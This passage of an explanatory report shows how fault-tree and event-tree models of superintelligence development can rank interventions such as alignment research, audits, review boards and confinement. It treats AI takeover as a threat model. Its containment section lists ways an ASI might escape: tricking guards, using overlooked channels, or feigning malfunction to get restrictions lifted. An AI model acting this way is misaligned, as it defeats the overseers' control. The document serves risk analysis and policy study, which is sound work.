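# Using Models of Superintelligence Development to Choose Between Interventions Against Existential Risk

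## What a model of superintelligence development is asked to decide

Some researchers think AI systems could one day far exceed human abilities, and that such a system could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world. Others find this far-fetched. Those who take the danger seriously have limited money and political influence, so they have to choose how to use them. For example, a foundation with ten million dollars and some standing with legislators could pay for alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, or it could campaign for a law requiring outside audits of AI developers. Both might help, and the foundation wants to know which would help more.

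Alignment research and audits are both less simple than their names suggest. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) notes that foundations, governments and AI laboratories pay for alignment research without any common measure of how much each project also advances AI capabilities. On audits, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) warns that risky work could continue in countries or institutions that regulation does not reach. The foundation also can't wait for all the evidence. Deadlines force most decisions before anyone has all the relevant information, as the US nuclear regulator's *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) observes.

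One way to compare the two options is to write down, step by step, how AI research could end in catastrophe, and then ask which step each option would change and by how much. A process model sets out these steps, along with the conditions and human decisions that lead from AI research to a superintelligence and its consequences. An intervention here is any policy or technical action meant to lower the probability of catastrophe.

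### The terms

An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI that is significantly more capable than humans across a wide range of domains. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses a stricter definition, which requires an ASI to be significantly more intelligent than humans "in all respects". The looser definition suits risk analysis better, since an AI could presumably take over the world without surpassing humans in every respect.

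Takeoff is the period in which AI systems improve their successors until one is superintelligent. An ASI has a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, when it is far enough ahead of everyone else to achieve complete world domination.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A disaster that killed billions might not qualify, because humanity might recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people could also permanently lose meaningful agency through gradual institutional change, without any disaster. Barrett and Baum's 2016 model has a vaguer endpoint, a "major global catastrophe", which they deliberately leave undefined. The model assumes that an ASI with decisive strategic advantage is not in itself a catastrophe. This assumption affects the foundation's choice. If losing control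 of the world already counts as the permanent loss, research that gives the ASI better goals once it is in control comes too late to prevent that loss, and measures that stop it from gaining control look better.

### Conditional probability and gates

The arithmetic of a process model rests on conditional probability: the probability of one event given that another has occurred. The probability of B given A is written P(B|A). The chance of rolling a two on a fair die is 1/6, but given that the number is even, it is 1/3. To get the probability that two events both happen, multiply the probability of one by the conditional probability of the other:

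P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a civilization-scale AI disaster, and a 30% chance that humanity never recovers if it happens. The probability of an existential catastrophe by that route is then 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a relation of this kind as an accounting identity, which holds whatever the numbers are and doesn't by itself determine them.

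Risk analysts often lay out such combinations in a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a catastrophe to the combinations of events that could cause it. The diagram joins events with AND gates, which require every event below them to occur, and OR gates, which require at least one. The probability formulas are simplest when the events are independent, meaning that one event occurring does not change the probability of another, so P(B|A) = P(B).

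- **AND gate:** multiply the probabilities. Two independent events with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 both occur with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.
- **OR gate:** take one minus the product of the complements, a complement being the probability that an event does not occur. With probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, at least one event occurs with probability 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28.

Adding 0.1 and 0.2 would give 0.30, which is too high because it counts twice the 0.02 of cases in which both events happen.

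*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA manual (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), describes a system that combines the two gates. Two pumps push water through one valve to a set of nozzles, and no water arrives if the valve fails closed OR if pump 1 AND pump 2 both fail. With illustrative failure probabilities of 0.01 for the valve and 0.05 for each pump, and assuming independent failures, both pumps fail with probability 0.0025, and the system fails with probability 1 − (0.99 × 0.9975), or about 1.2%.

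That figure assumes that the pumps fail independently, and they may not. One manufacturing defect could stop both if they came from the same factory. If the second pump fails half the time when the first one does, the probability that both fail rises tenfold, to 0.025. The system then fails about 3.5% of the time, though neither pump has become less reliable on its own. Models of AI risk have the same problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a review that grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current models assume independence and that the assumption is "rarely justified". An AI that is good at writing malware, for instance, is probably also good at hiding it.

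### Why the size of the risk does not settle the choice

A process model is different from a single overall probability of doom, or "p(doom)", though people often confuse the two. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines p(doom) as a subjective probability that AI will have existentially catastrophic outcomes, and adds that no standard method for calculating it exists. Estimates vary a good deal. The current version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that leaders of AI companies have mentioned figures of about 10–25% in interviews. It also cites the forecasting platform Metaculus, where the mean estimate for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% as of March 2026, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. These numbers do not measure quite the same thing, since "doom" often includes outcomes that people survive. Even if everyone agreed on a definition and a number,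 the foundation would still not know what to fund.

Suppose two analysts both put the risk of catastrophe at 9%. In their shared model, a catastrophe happens only if an ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage and then uses it to cause one. The first analyst thinks that an ASI will very probably gain the advantage but will probably be benign. The second thinks that an ASI will very probably not gain the advantage but would probably cause a catastrophe if it did. Assume that alignment research would lower the probability that an ASI with the advantage causes a catastrophe by five percentage points, and that audits would lower the probability that an ASI gains the advantage by the same amount, perhaps by catching developers who skip precautions.

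| | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that an ASI gains decisive strategic advantage | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Probability that it then causes a catastrophe | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Overall risk | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Fall in risk from alignment research | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Fall in risk from audits | 0.005 | 0.045 |

The first analyst should fund research and the second should back audits, each by a factor of nine, and their p(doom) is identical. What the foundation needs for each option is a difference:

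change in risk = P(catastrophe if nothing is done) − P(catastrophe if the option goes ahead)

The ranking then depends on how each option changes the probability of its step. If each option had halved that probability instead of lowering it by five points, both analysts would have found the two options equal, at 0.045. The statement "audits help with containment and research helps with goals" is therefore too vague to rank them.

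The overall risk does not determine which of two ways of spending money on AI is better, but it is still worth knowing. It caps what any intervention can achieve, since nobody can remove more than 9 percentage points from a 9% risk, and it helps the foundation decide whether to spend its money on AI or on pandemics.

A forecast of when a capability will arrive is insufficient for a similar reason. Barrett and Baum (2017) describe the risk as a race in which catastrophe follows unless safety measures are ready before an ASI is. Suppose two people agree that an ASI will arrive in 2035, but one expects adequate safety methods by 2033 and the other by 2040. They should disagree sharply about the value of a five-year delay. A process model needs the arrival date, the date when safety methods will be ready, and an account of how an intervention would change either date.

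### Where the approach comes from

Fault tree analysis is older than the worry about superintelligence. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, it came out of American aerospace and missile programmes in the 1960s. Early in the Apollo project, someone calculated the probability of sending astronauts to the Moon and returning them safely. The result was unacceptably low, which discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

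Jackson and colleagues trace the logic of quantified risk assessment to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. They call it the first large-scale use of fault trees for a complex engineered system. The study broke a reactor catastrophe into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities, a procedure generally called probabilistic risk assessment. Wider use came later, and NASA's manual dates the nuclear industry's own adoption of the procedure to the years after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

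These models also grew out of the literature on catastrophic risk from AI, including work by Bostrom and by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. That literature supplied scenarios but few numbers. Jackson and colleagues complain that it is still largely qualitative, with few methods for assigning probabilities to scenarios or comparing them, which makes it hard to use for prioritizing safeguards.

*AI Researcher Seth Baum* (Kumar, 2016), a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, reports a recommended grant of $100,000 for Baum's project, "Evaluation of Safe Development Pathways for Artificial Superintelligence". The team planned to model the steps by which people could build an artificial superintelligence (ASI), estimate how likely each step was and when it might happen, and calculate how much various actions would help. Baum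 acknowledged the difficulty: "Computers have never taken over the world and killed everyone before." The grant helped pay for a 2016 paper by Barrett and Baum, which presents a fault tree model called ASI-PATH. The paper includes the steps and the interventions but no probabilities, which Barrett and Baum left to future work because they thought many of the values too uncertain to estimate without much more research. A foundation therefore could not yet use the model to decide which interventions to fund.

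### Three uses

A process model could help the foundation rank interventions, screen out weak ones, and find what to learn next. Barrett and Baum (2017) also argue that the insight and better communication that come from building a model are often more valuable than its outputs. That may well be true, but the claim seems hard to disprove, unlike a ranking.

Jackson and colleagues point out that two models could give very different estimates of expected damage and still both rank intervention A above B and B above C. They also suggest that rough, directional estimates may be enough for setting priorities, though not for declaring that a system has crossed a danger threshold. Their work is mainly about the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and in biological and other weapons, and it covers only part of the problem of losing control of AI, so applying these points to superintelligence requires some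 care. Agreement between models is also weak evidence if they share a mistake, since two models that both assume independence, for example, can produce the same wrong ranking.

Screening out an intervention requires even less, because an upper bound on its benefit is often enough. In the pump and valve example, if the pumps fail independently, a pump 1 that never failed would cut the system's failure probability by only about 0.25 percentage points, while halving the valve's failure rate would cut it by about 0.5. The engineers can therefore drop the pump upgrade without knowing how good it is. But if the pumps tend to fail together, a perfect pump 1 would cut the failure probability by about 2.5 points and the better valve still by about 0.5, so assuming independence would lead the engineers to drop the best option. Screening can also go wrong when the model leaves out a pathway to failure.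 Stamatelatos and colleagues stress that a fault tree covers only the faults that the analyst judges realistic, so an intervention that blocks a missing pathway will look worthless.

To decide what to learn next, the foundation can estimate the value of information, which is how much better a decision would be if a given uncertainty were removed before it is made. Suppose the foundation thinks the two analysts in the table are equally likely to be right. Research and audits then each lower the risk by 0.025 on average. If the foundation could first find out which analyst was right, it would always pick the better option and lower the risk by 0.045 on average. The information is therefore worth 0.02, or two percentage points of catastrophe risk, which is nearly as much as either intervention. A more precise estimate of p(doom) would be worth nothing here, because both analysts already agree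 on it. These values are upper bounds, since no real study removes all the uncertainty.

Vesely and colleagues use a Professor Jones as a cautionary example. Jones, who is well funded and very senior, starts to investigate one part of a problem, finds a fascinating question there, follows it to another, and steadily drifts away from what the decision requires. When it is time to decide, essential information is missing, though the same effort could have produced it if directed at the right questions.

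## Stating the decision: who chooses, between which options, to avoid what

The foundation in the previous section had two options, alignment research and a campaign for audits, and a loose aim of making catastrophe less likely. Decision analysis, a set of methods for structuring choices under uncertainty, requires the options and the aim to be more precise. In their 2017 chapter, Barrett and Baum reduce a risk decision to a set of options and a set of objectives, the goals the decision-maker wants to achieve.

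The number of possible actions is infinite, so the analyst has to select a few, each ideally representing an important class. The list should also include doing nothing. The analysis can only identify the best option on the list. If a foundation compares only research and audits, for example, the analysis won't show whether paying for whistleblowers' lawyers would do more.

### Who is choosing

Different actors have different options. A government can pass a law, sign a treaty or order covert action. A laboratory can pause its own training or let outside evaluators in. The foundation can do none of these things, but it can pay for research or for a campaign that makes a law more likely. A researcher can choose what to work on and what to publish. Barrett and Baum warn that some research on ASI could raise the risk, and advise against openly publishing non-obvious findings that would help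 someone with bad intentions.

An option for one actor is therefore an uncertain event for another. Congress can choose to pass an audit law, whereas the foundation can only change the probability that Congress passes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a federal audit law would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points and that a campaign would raise its chance of passing from 30% to 34%. The campaign's expected effect is then to lower the risk by 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 percentage points. An analyst who credits the foundation with the law's full effect overstates the campaign's effect by a factor of 25. Estimates for research grants need a similar adjustment, since the project may fail or another funder might have paid for it anyway.

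### Options in the research literature

Barrett and Baum's 2017 chapter describes three groups of policies. One is regulation, backed by treaties or trade agreements. It could restrict risky research, though not all of it, and it could also be expensive and get in the way of harmless work.

Another option is covert action by security agencies against dangerous projects. The cited precedent is Stuxnet, a computer virus reportedly used against Iran's nuclear programme. Sabotage can slow a project for a while, but it can also provoke a public backlash, harden the project leaders' resolve and give them a reason to hide the project. Hiding also makes other options less effective, because a hidden project escapes regulators and auditors.

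Governments, companies and foundations could also fund safety measures. These would have to be ready before ASI arrives, and researchers disagree about which ones would work.

The 2016 pathway model by Barrett and Baum has a more detailed list of five interventions, which they do not claim is complete.

| Intervention | What it would do | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Review boards | Judge how risky particular ASI projects are, then block, defund or redirect them | Riskiness is hard to judge, and a national board may miss foreign and secret projects |
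| Encouraging safety research | Fund safety work, create open platforms for safe development, build norms of responsibility | Informal encouragement may lack the clout of an institution |
| Human enhancement | Help people keep up with AI, for example through brain-computer interfaces | Enhanced people might build an unsafe ASI, and the technology may come too late |
| Confinement | Build limits into an AI's hardware or software, for example so that it can only answer questions | An ASI might trick or persuade the people guarding it |
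| Enforcement by other AIs | Use AIs to stop another AI from gaining decisive strategic advantage | The enforcing AIs must be both able and motivated to do it |

One existing example of a review board is at the US Department of Health and Human Services, which reviews biomedical research that could be misused. The review helps determine whether the department funds a project and what precautions the researchers must take.

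These interventions act at different points on the path to catastrophe, which the next section describes. They also overlap. For example, a review board could require developers to confine their AIs, so adding the benefit of review boards to the benefit of confinement would count some of that benefit twice.

### Options in 2025 and 2026

The options that legislators and companies debated in 2026 are mostly more specific versions of these.

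A training pause is a temporary form of what Barrett and Baum call relinquishment, or giving up the development of ASI. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's overview, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI risks. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in September 2026. The pause would end when the agency is set up, even if AI were no safer by then, and most of the pause's value would depend on what the agency did next. One criterion in the bill's definition of superintelligence is the ability to accelerate AI research, so depending on how the criteria combine, the bill might cover systems that fall well short of an ASI as defined here.

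Another option is to require a safety case before a large training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer would have to justify the run before starting it, whereas an audit mostly examines what the developer has already done. The weakness of this requirement is that nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet, so the argument would have to rest on forecasts of what the training will produce.

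International agreements to pace development would address the gaps that national rules leave. Barrett and Baum (2016) suggest a treaty because review boards cannot reach across borders. To be usable, this option would have to name the participating countries, the activity they limit and how they check on each other. "A treaty" could mean anything from a shared statement of concern to inspectors in data centres, and these would have very different effects on the risk.

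Companies have started with something more modest. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the leaders of frontier AI companies called in September 2026 for pacing AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. These are outside experts who work within a company and examine its systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give them "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants.

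The actual terms are narrower than the pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment, OpenAI approves its staff, and Transluce says the access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project with six people. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organizations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026),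 Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but says it does not meet Altman's commitment, which seems fair.

An analyst should treat the pledge and the pilot as separate options. Under the pilot's terms, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings. A takeoff might well begin with an internal model, and in that case the pilot would reduce the risk only if the committee or the company acted on what Transluce found. Apollo Research says that embedded evaluations in general "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions.

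### Making one option precise

"Audits" is also too vague to analyse. Illinois adopted a precise version in July 2026, when it became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden, gives the details an analyst needs.

| Element | The Illinois audit requirement |
|---|---|
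| Actor | The state of Illinois, with enforcement by its attorney general |
| Start date | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later |
| Coverage | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Requirement | A yearly audit by an independent third party, and publication of a redacted report |
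| Cost | Developers hire the auditor, and the state may charge them fees to cover its administration |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| Baseline without it | Similar state laws with no audit requirement, plus voluntary assessments |

Spelling out the audit option shows its limits. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act, including the developer's own published plan for managing catastrophic risk, so a developer could pass by following a poor plan. A company with little revenue could train an enormous model without being audited. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would narrow this gap by also covering developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The fines are small, since $3 million is 0.6% of revenue for a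 company that only just qualifies and a much smaller share for the largest ones. If takeoff happened in 2027, the audits would also come too late to help.

The baseline is what would happen without the option, and people often mistake it for the present situation. According to Tam's *United States*, California's law starts in January 2026 and New York's in January 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the Illinois act borrows many of its core obligations from these two laws. So most of what the act requires would apply to many of the same companies anyway, and the audit is the main addition. Developers have also begun some assessments voluntarily. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI links its pilot to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it agreed to independent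 assessments of its safety controls.

The foundation's baseline includes the Illinois act. Stated precisely, its option might be to spend $10 million in 2027 on a campaign for a federal audit law. Suppose the risk would be 9% with no audits anywhere, 8.8% with the Illinois audits, and 8.7% with federal audits as well. The federal law would then reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Comparing it with a world without audits would make the reduction look three times as large, at 0.3 points.

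A federal law could make things worse. The Anthropic draft would override some state laws on outside evaluation, so if Congress replaced the Illinois audits with weaker ones, the risk could rise above 8.8%. In a coalition letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asks Congress to make audits mandatory and to let states go further. Congress was already considering audits in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that one of the bill's sponsors was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The foundation's baseline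 should therefore include some probability that Congress passes a good audit law without the foundation's help.

### Choosing the objective

The most ambitious approach is to put a value on every outcome in a common unit, such as dollars or welfare, and choose the option with the highest expected value:

expected value of an option = sum over all outcomes of P(outcome given the option) × value of the outcome

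When the values measure how much the decision-maker cares about each outcome, economists call this expected utility. Extinction is hard to include because nobody agrees on its value. The published estimates that Barrett and Baum collected in 2017 range from $600 trillion, in a 2004 book by the jurist Richard Posner, to infinity. At $600 trillion, a $10 million grant is worth making if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than about one in 60 million. If the loss is infinite, any reduction in that probability justifies any expense. But every option that leaves some chance of extinction then has an expected value of minus infinity, so the formula cannot rank those options.

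Cost-effectiveness analysis fixes the objective and looks for the cheapest way to achieve it, so nobody has to agree on the value of preventing extinction. If one grant costs c₁ and lowers the risk by r₁, and another costs c₂ and lowers it by r₂, the analyst compares r₁/c₁ with r₂/c₂. Multiplying both ratios by the value of preventing extinction would not change which is larger, as long as that value is finite.

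Barrett and Baum suggest avoiding ASI catastrophe as the fixed objective. No option guarantees that, so the analyst still has to set either a target level of risk or a budget. Suppose the risk is 9%. Safety research costing $1 billion would lower it to 8%, and worldwide relinquishment costing $2 trillion would lower it to 1%. Research is far more cost-effective, at $1 billion per percentage point against $250 billion for relinquishment. But if the objective is to bring the risk below 2%, relinquishment is the only one of the two that is enough. The foundation's budget is fixed, so it wants the largest reduction in risk that $10 million can buy.

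### What a fixed objective leaves out

The $2 trillion in that example covers what governments would spend, and leaves out the benefits of ASI that people would forgo. Let B be the value of a safe ASI, L the loss from a catastrophe, and p the probability that building an ASI ends in one. On expected value, building an ASI beats never building one if

(1 − p) × B > p × L

At a risk of 9%, this holds whenever B is more than about a tenth of L. Barrett and Baum say that the value of solving society's problems could be at least as large as the value of preventing extinction. If the two were equal, building an ASI would be worthwhile at any risk below 50%. Many people would reject that conclusion, perhaps because they think no improvement in human life is worth as much as its continuation. Cost-effectiveness analysis leaves out B, so it doesn't address this disagreement about values. When B is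 counted, a pause is much easier to justify than relinquishment, because a pause only delays the benefits.

Barrett and Baum's 2016 paper points out that a safe ASI might also help to prevent other catastrophes. If it would prevent a pandemic that would otherwise end humanity, relinquishment would lower the risk from ASI but raise the risk from pandemics. An objective that covers existential catastrophe from any cause would include both effects.

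An objective that counts only existential catastrophe also assigns no value to an intervention that prevents a cyberattack from killing 10,000 people. Legislators usually set a much lower threshold. The Illinois General Assembly defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This definition puts a chemical attack that seriously injures 60 people in the same category as human extinction. A developer could satisfy the law by concentrating on the smaller, likelier harms, and an analyst who used the definition would rank measures against those harms highest.

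The ASI's own interests might matter as well. Many ethical theories count the experiences or preferences of every sentient being, and Barrett and Baum note that an ASI's would then arguably count if it were sentient, though they consider the question very difficult. Of the five interventions, confinement would be the most affected, because confining a sentient being might wrong it, and a cost-effectiveness analysis would count only the money spent on confinement.

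How much these omissions matter depends on which options the foundation is comparing. Alignment research and audits both allow AI development to continue, and neither involves confining anyone, so leaving out the benefits of ASI and its moral standing probably won't change their ranking. Leaving out harms short of extinction could change it, since audits might prevent many ordinary accidents. If the foundation also considers a campaign for a long pause, the forgone benefits could outweigh everything else in the comparison. The foundation would then have to put some value on those benefits, or at least state them next to the risk reduction and defend the trade-off.

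## Drawing the pathway from development to catastrophe

The two-step model that the foundation's analysts shared is too coarse to show where a real intervention would act. An audit might catch a developer who has no containment, or one who made a coding error in a sound safety technique, and these failures occur at different points on the path. To tell them apart, an analyst has to split the steps into smaller ones, and the choice of diagram affects which questions the analyst can use the model to answer.

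### Fault trees, event trees and influence diagrams

To build a fault tree, the analyst writes the catastrophe at the top and asks what would directly cause it. The answers form the next layer, and an AND or OR gate joins them to the top. The analyst repeats the question for each new event, stopping at events whose probability someone can estimate or that an intervention can change.

Suppose a catastrophe requires that a developer builds an ASI AND that containment fails AND that the ASI's goals are unsafe. Containment fails if the developer uses none OR if the ASI escapes. The bottom events can then produce the catastrophe in two ways:

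- a developer builds an ASI, uses no containment, and the goals are unsafe
- a developer builds an ASI, the ASI escapes, and the goals are unsafe

Engineers call these minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the top event. They are useful even without probability estimates. Unsafe goals appear in both sets, so reliably making goals safe would block both routes to the catastrophe, whereas a law against uncontained systems would block only one.

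An event tree records the order of events, which a basic fault tree does not. It starts from one event and branches forward, and the probability of each branch depends on what has already happened. In an example with invented numbers, a developer has just built an AI that can improve itself, and takeoff is slow with probability 0.6 and fast with probability 0.4. Containment holds with probability 0.5 in a slow takeoff and 0.1 in a fast one. If it fails, the ASI's goals are safe with probability 0.7 after a slow takeoff and 0.5 after a fast one.

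| Takeoff | Containment | Goals | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Holds | Either | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
| Slow | Fails | Safe | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| Slow | Fails | Unsafe | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Fast | Holds | Either | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |
| Fast | Fails | Safe | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.18 |
| Fast | Fails | Unsafe | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.18 |

The risk of catastrophe is 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27. An emergency team that needs weeks to act could help only in a slow takeoff. If it raised the chance that containment holds in a slow takeoff from 50% to 80%, the risk would fall by 0.054. A measure that cut the probability of a fast takeoff from 0.4 to 0.3 would lower the risk by 0.03. The drawback of event trees is their size, since each yes-or-no question can double the number of rows, and ten questions can produce 1,024. Engineers often use an event tree for the main sequence and a fault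 tree to estimate the probability of each branch.

Neither tree represents decisions. An influence diagram adds decision nodes to a network of uncertain events. An arrow from the decision "require audits" to the event "developer uses no containment" means that the probability of the event depends on the decision. The modeler therefore needs at least two probabilities for the event, for example 0.5 without audits and 0.4 with them. Many influence diagrams also have a node for the value of the outcome, so that software can search for the best decision.

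### The six conditions of ASI-PATH

ASI-PATH, Barrett and Baum's 2016 model, uses a fault tree for the pathway and influence-diagram arrows for the interventions. Its scenario starts with a seed AI, which can improve its own hardware or software and so produce more intelligent successors. The seed AI takes off and becomes an ASI, which gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to cause a catastrophe.

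An AND gate at the top joins two events, an ASI gaining the advantage and its actions being unsafe. Each event requires three conditions, so a catastrophe requires all six.

| Condition | Why it might not hold |
|---|---|
| *For an ASI to gain the advantage:* | |
| Takeoff to superintelligence is possible | Humans may be unable to build human-level AI, or such an AI may be unable to design better ones |
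| Someone creates a seed AI | The projects could fail, or nobody might start one |
| Containment fails | Limits on the takeoff or on the resulting ASI might hold |
| *For its actions to be unsafe:* | |
| Human attempts to make its goals safe fail | Researchers might find a method in time |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | Some authors expect very intelligent minds to become cooperative |
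| Nothing deters the ASI | It might decide that a catastrophe was against its own interests |

Some of these conditions may be nearly certain. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argues that almost any simple goal, even playing chess well, could be unsafe, because an AI might hoard the world's resources to play better. Bostrom argues that nobody could deter an ASI that had a decisive strategic advantage. If he is right, the last condition has a probability of 1 and can be left out of the calculation.

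If each of the six conditions has a probability of 0.9, the catastrophe has a probability of 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. The probability of each condition has to be conditional on the earlier ones holding. For instance, if containment has failed, the developers may well have been careless, which makes it more likely that their work on the AI's goals failed too.

Barrett and Baum's ASI-PATH model covers only catastrophes that follow from a takeoff. It leaves out catastrophes that people deliberately cause with AI, unless an ASI takes control along the way, and a gradual loss of human influence. Replacing "unsafe" with "safe" in the top layer turns it into a model of how an ASI could gain control and do no harm.

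### Routes to a seed AI

Barrett and Baum divide seed AIs into AIs of novel design and whole brain emulations, with a spare branch for anything else. The novel designs include:

- **Artificial general intelligence**, which is at about human level or better in all respects. One possible source is a network of AIs, as in Bostrom's suggestion that the internet might "wake up".
- **A self-improvement specialist**, which is worse than humans at most things but unusually good at coding and AI research.
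- **Neuromorphic AI**, which copies part of the human brain. It might have human patterns of thought without human motivations, which could make its goals harder to make safe.

A whole brain emulation would be a working digital copy of a human brain. Making one requires scanning a brain in enough detail, translating the scan into a digital model, and running the model. If each step had a probability of 0.5, this route would have a probability of 0.125.

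A separate arrow connects review boards to each route because a board may be more effective against some routes than others. A neuromorphic project might need a large dedicated team, which a board could find and stop. An AI that emerged from a network would be harder to stop, since the network might already be part of everyday infrastructure.

The routes meet at an OR gate, so blocking one may achieve little. Suppose the neuromorphic route has a 0.2 probability of producing a seed AI and the other routes together have an independent probability of 0.6. The chance of a seed AI is then 1 − (0.8 × 0.4) = 0.68. A board that stopped all neuromorphic research would lower it only to 0.60, and perhaps less far if the researchers moved to another route.

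The date when a seed AI is built also affects both sides of the tree. Barrett and Baum cite the argument that an early seed AI would run on slower hardware, which would make its takeoff slower and easier to contain. But an early seed AI leaves less time to work out how to make its goals safe. Suppose a pause lowers the probability of unsafe goals from 0.4 to 0.3 but, because hardware improves in the meantime, raises the probability that containment fails from 0.5 to 0.7. The product of the two rises from 0.20 to 0.21, so the pause slightly increases the risk, but an analyst who drew only the arrow from the pause to goal safety would recommend it.

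### How containment fails

Containment can work by limiting the takeoff or by restricting the ASI afterwards. Barrett and Baum describe the gate between the two inconsistently. They first write that containment fails if takeoff limits fail *or* if superintelligence containment fails, but then restate this as a seed AI taking off *and* nothing containing the resulting ASI. They define containment failure as an ASI gaining decisive strategic advantage, which requires both failures, so AND seems to be the right gate.

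Suppose takeoff limits fail with probability 0.6 and superintelligence containment fails with probability 0.8, independently. With an AND gate, containment as a whole fails with probability 0.48, and halving the failure rate of takeoff limits lowers this by 0.24. With an OR gate, it fails with probability 0.92, and the same improvement lowers this by 0.06. An analyst who modeled the sentence containing "or" would therefore underestimate the benefit of improving takeoff limits by a factor of four.

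A takeoff is hard if it happens too fast for people to intervene, and soft otherwise. Either kind can come from more hardware, faster hardware or smarter software, which gives six branches. Human enhancement could help only in the three soft branches, because even enhanced humans could not keep up with a hard takeoff. It might work best when the AI depends on faster hardware, since people could control the equipment needed to make that hardware. There may be almost no soft takeoffs from more hardware, because an AI that can take more hardware than its designers intended could perhaps take most of the world's hardware at once, which would make the takeoff hard.

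Superintelligence containment fails if the developers don't use it OR if the ASI escapes. Developers might not use it because they can't, think it would not work, or want the ASI to gain the advantage. Review boards target this branch, since they could require containment. An ASI might escape by tricking its guards, using a channel that the designers overlooked, or pretending to malfunction so that someone switches the restrictions off. Confinement and enforcement by other AIs target the escape branch.

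Better confinement methods do not reduce the risk from developers who use none. Suppose half of developers use no confinement, and a confined ASI escapes 60% of the time.

| | No containment | Escape if contained | Containment fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Better confinement | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Review boards | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.475 |

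On their own, the two measures lower the probability of failure by 0.15 and 0.10. Together they lower it by 0.325, more than the sum, because the boards lead more developers to use the better method. An analyst who adds up separate benefits can therefore underestimate the benefit of a package as well as overestimate it.

The arrows also don't show whether a factor raises or lowers the risk. Barrett and Baum note an argument that connecting an AI to the outside world could sometimes make it safer. If so, confinement could raise the risk in those cases, and the diagram would look the same.

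### How attempts at goal safety fail

For the fourth condition, Barrett and Baum distinguish two approaches to making an ASI's goals safe, and again add a spare branch. Some researchers want a mathematical proof, before launch, that the safety measures are correct. A proof could show, for instance, that the AI's goals would not change as it improved itself. It would give high confidence but not certainty, and requiring one could delay the launch. Others want to train the AI towards safe goals during takeoff with rewards and punishments, somewhat as parents raise a child. This would allow an earlier launch, which could matter to a developer in a race, but it requires a soft takeoff. Supporters of proofs reply that such training may give developers false confidence that the goals will stay safe outside it.

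Any of these approaches can fail in five ways:

- **No attempt:** nobody tries the approach.
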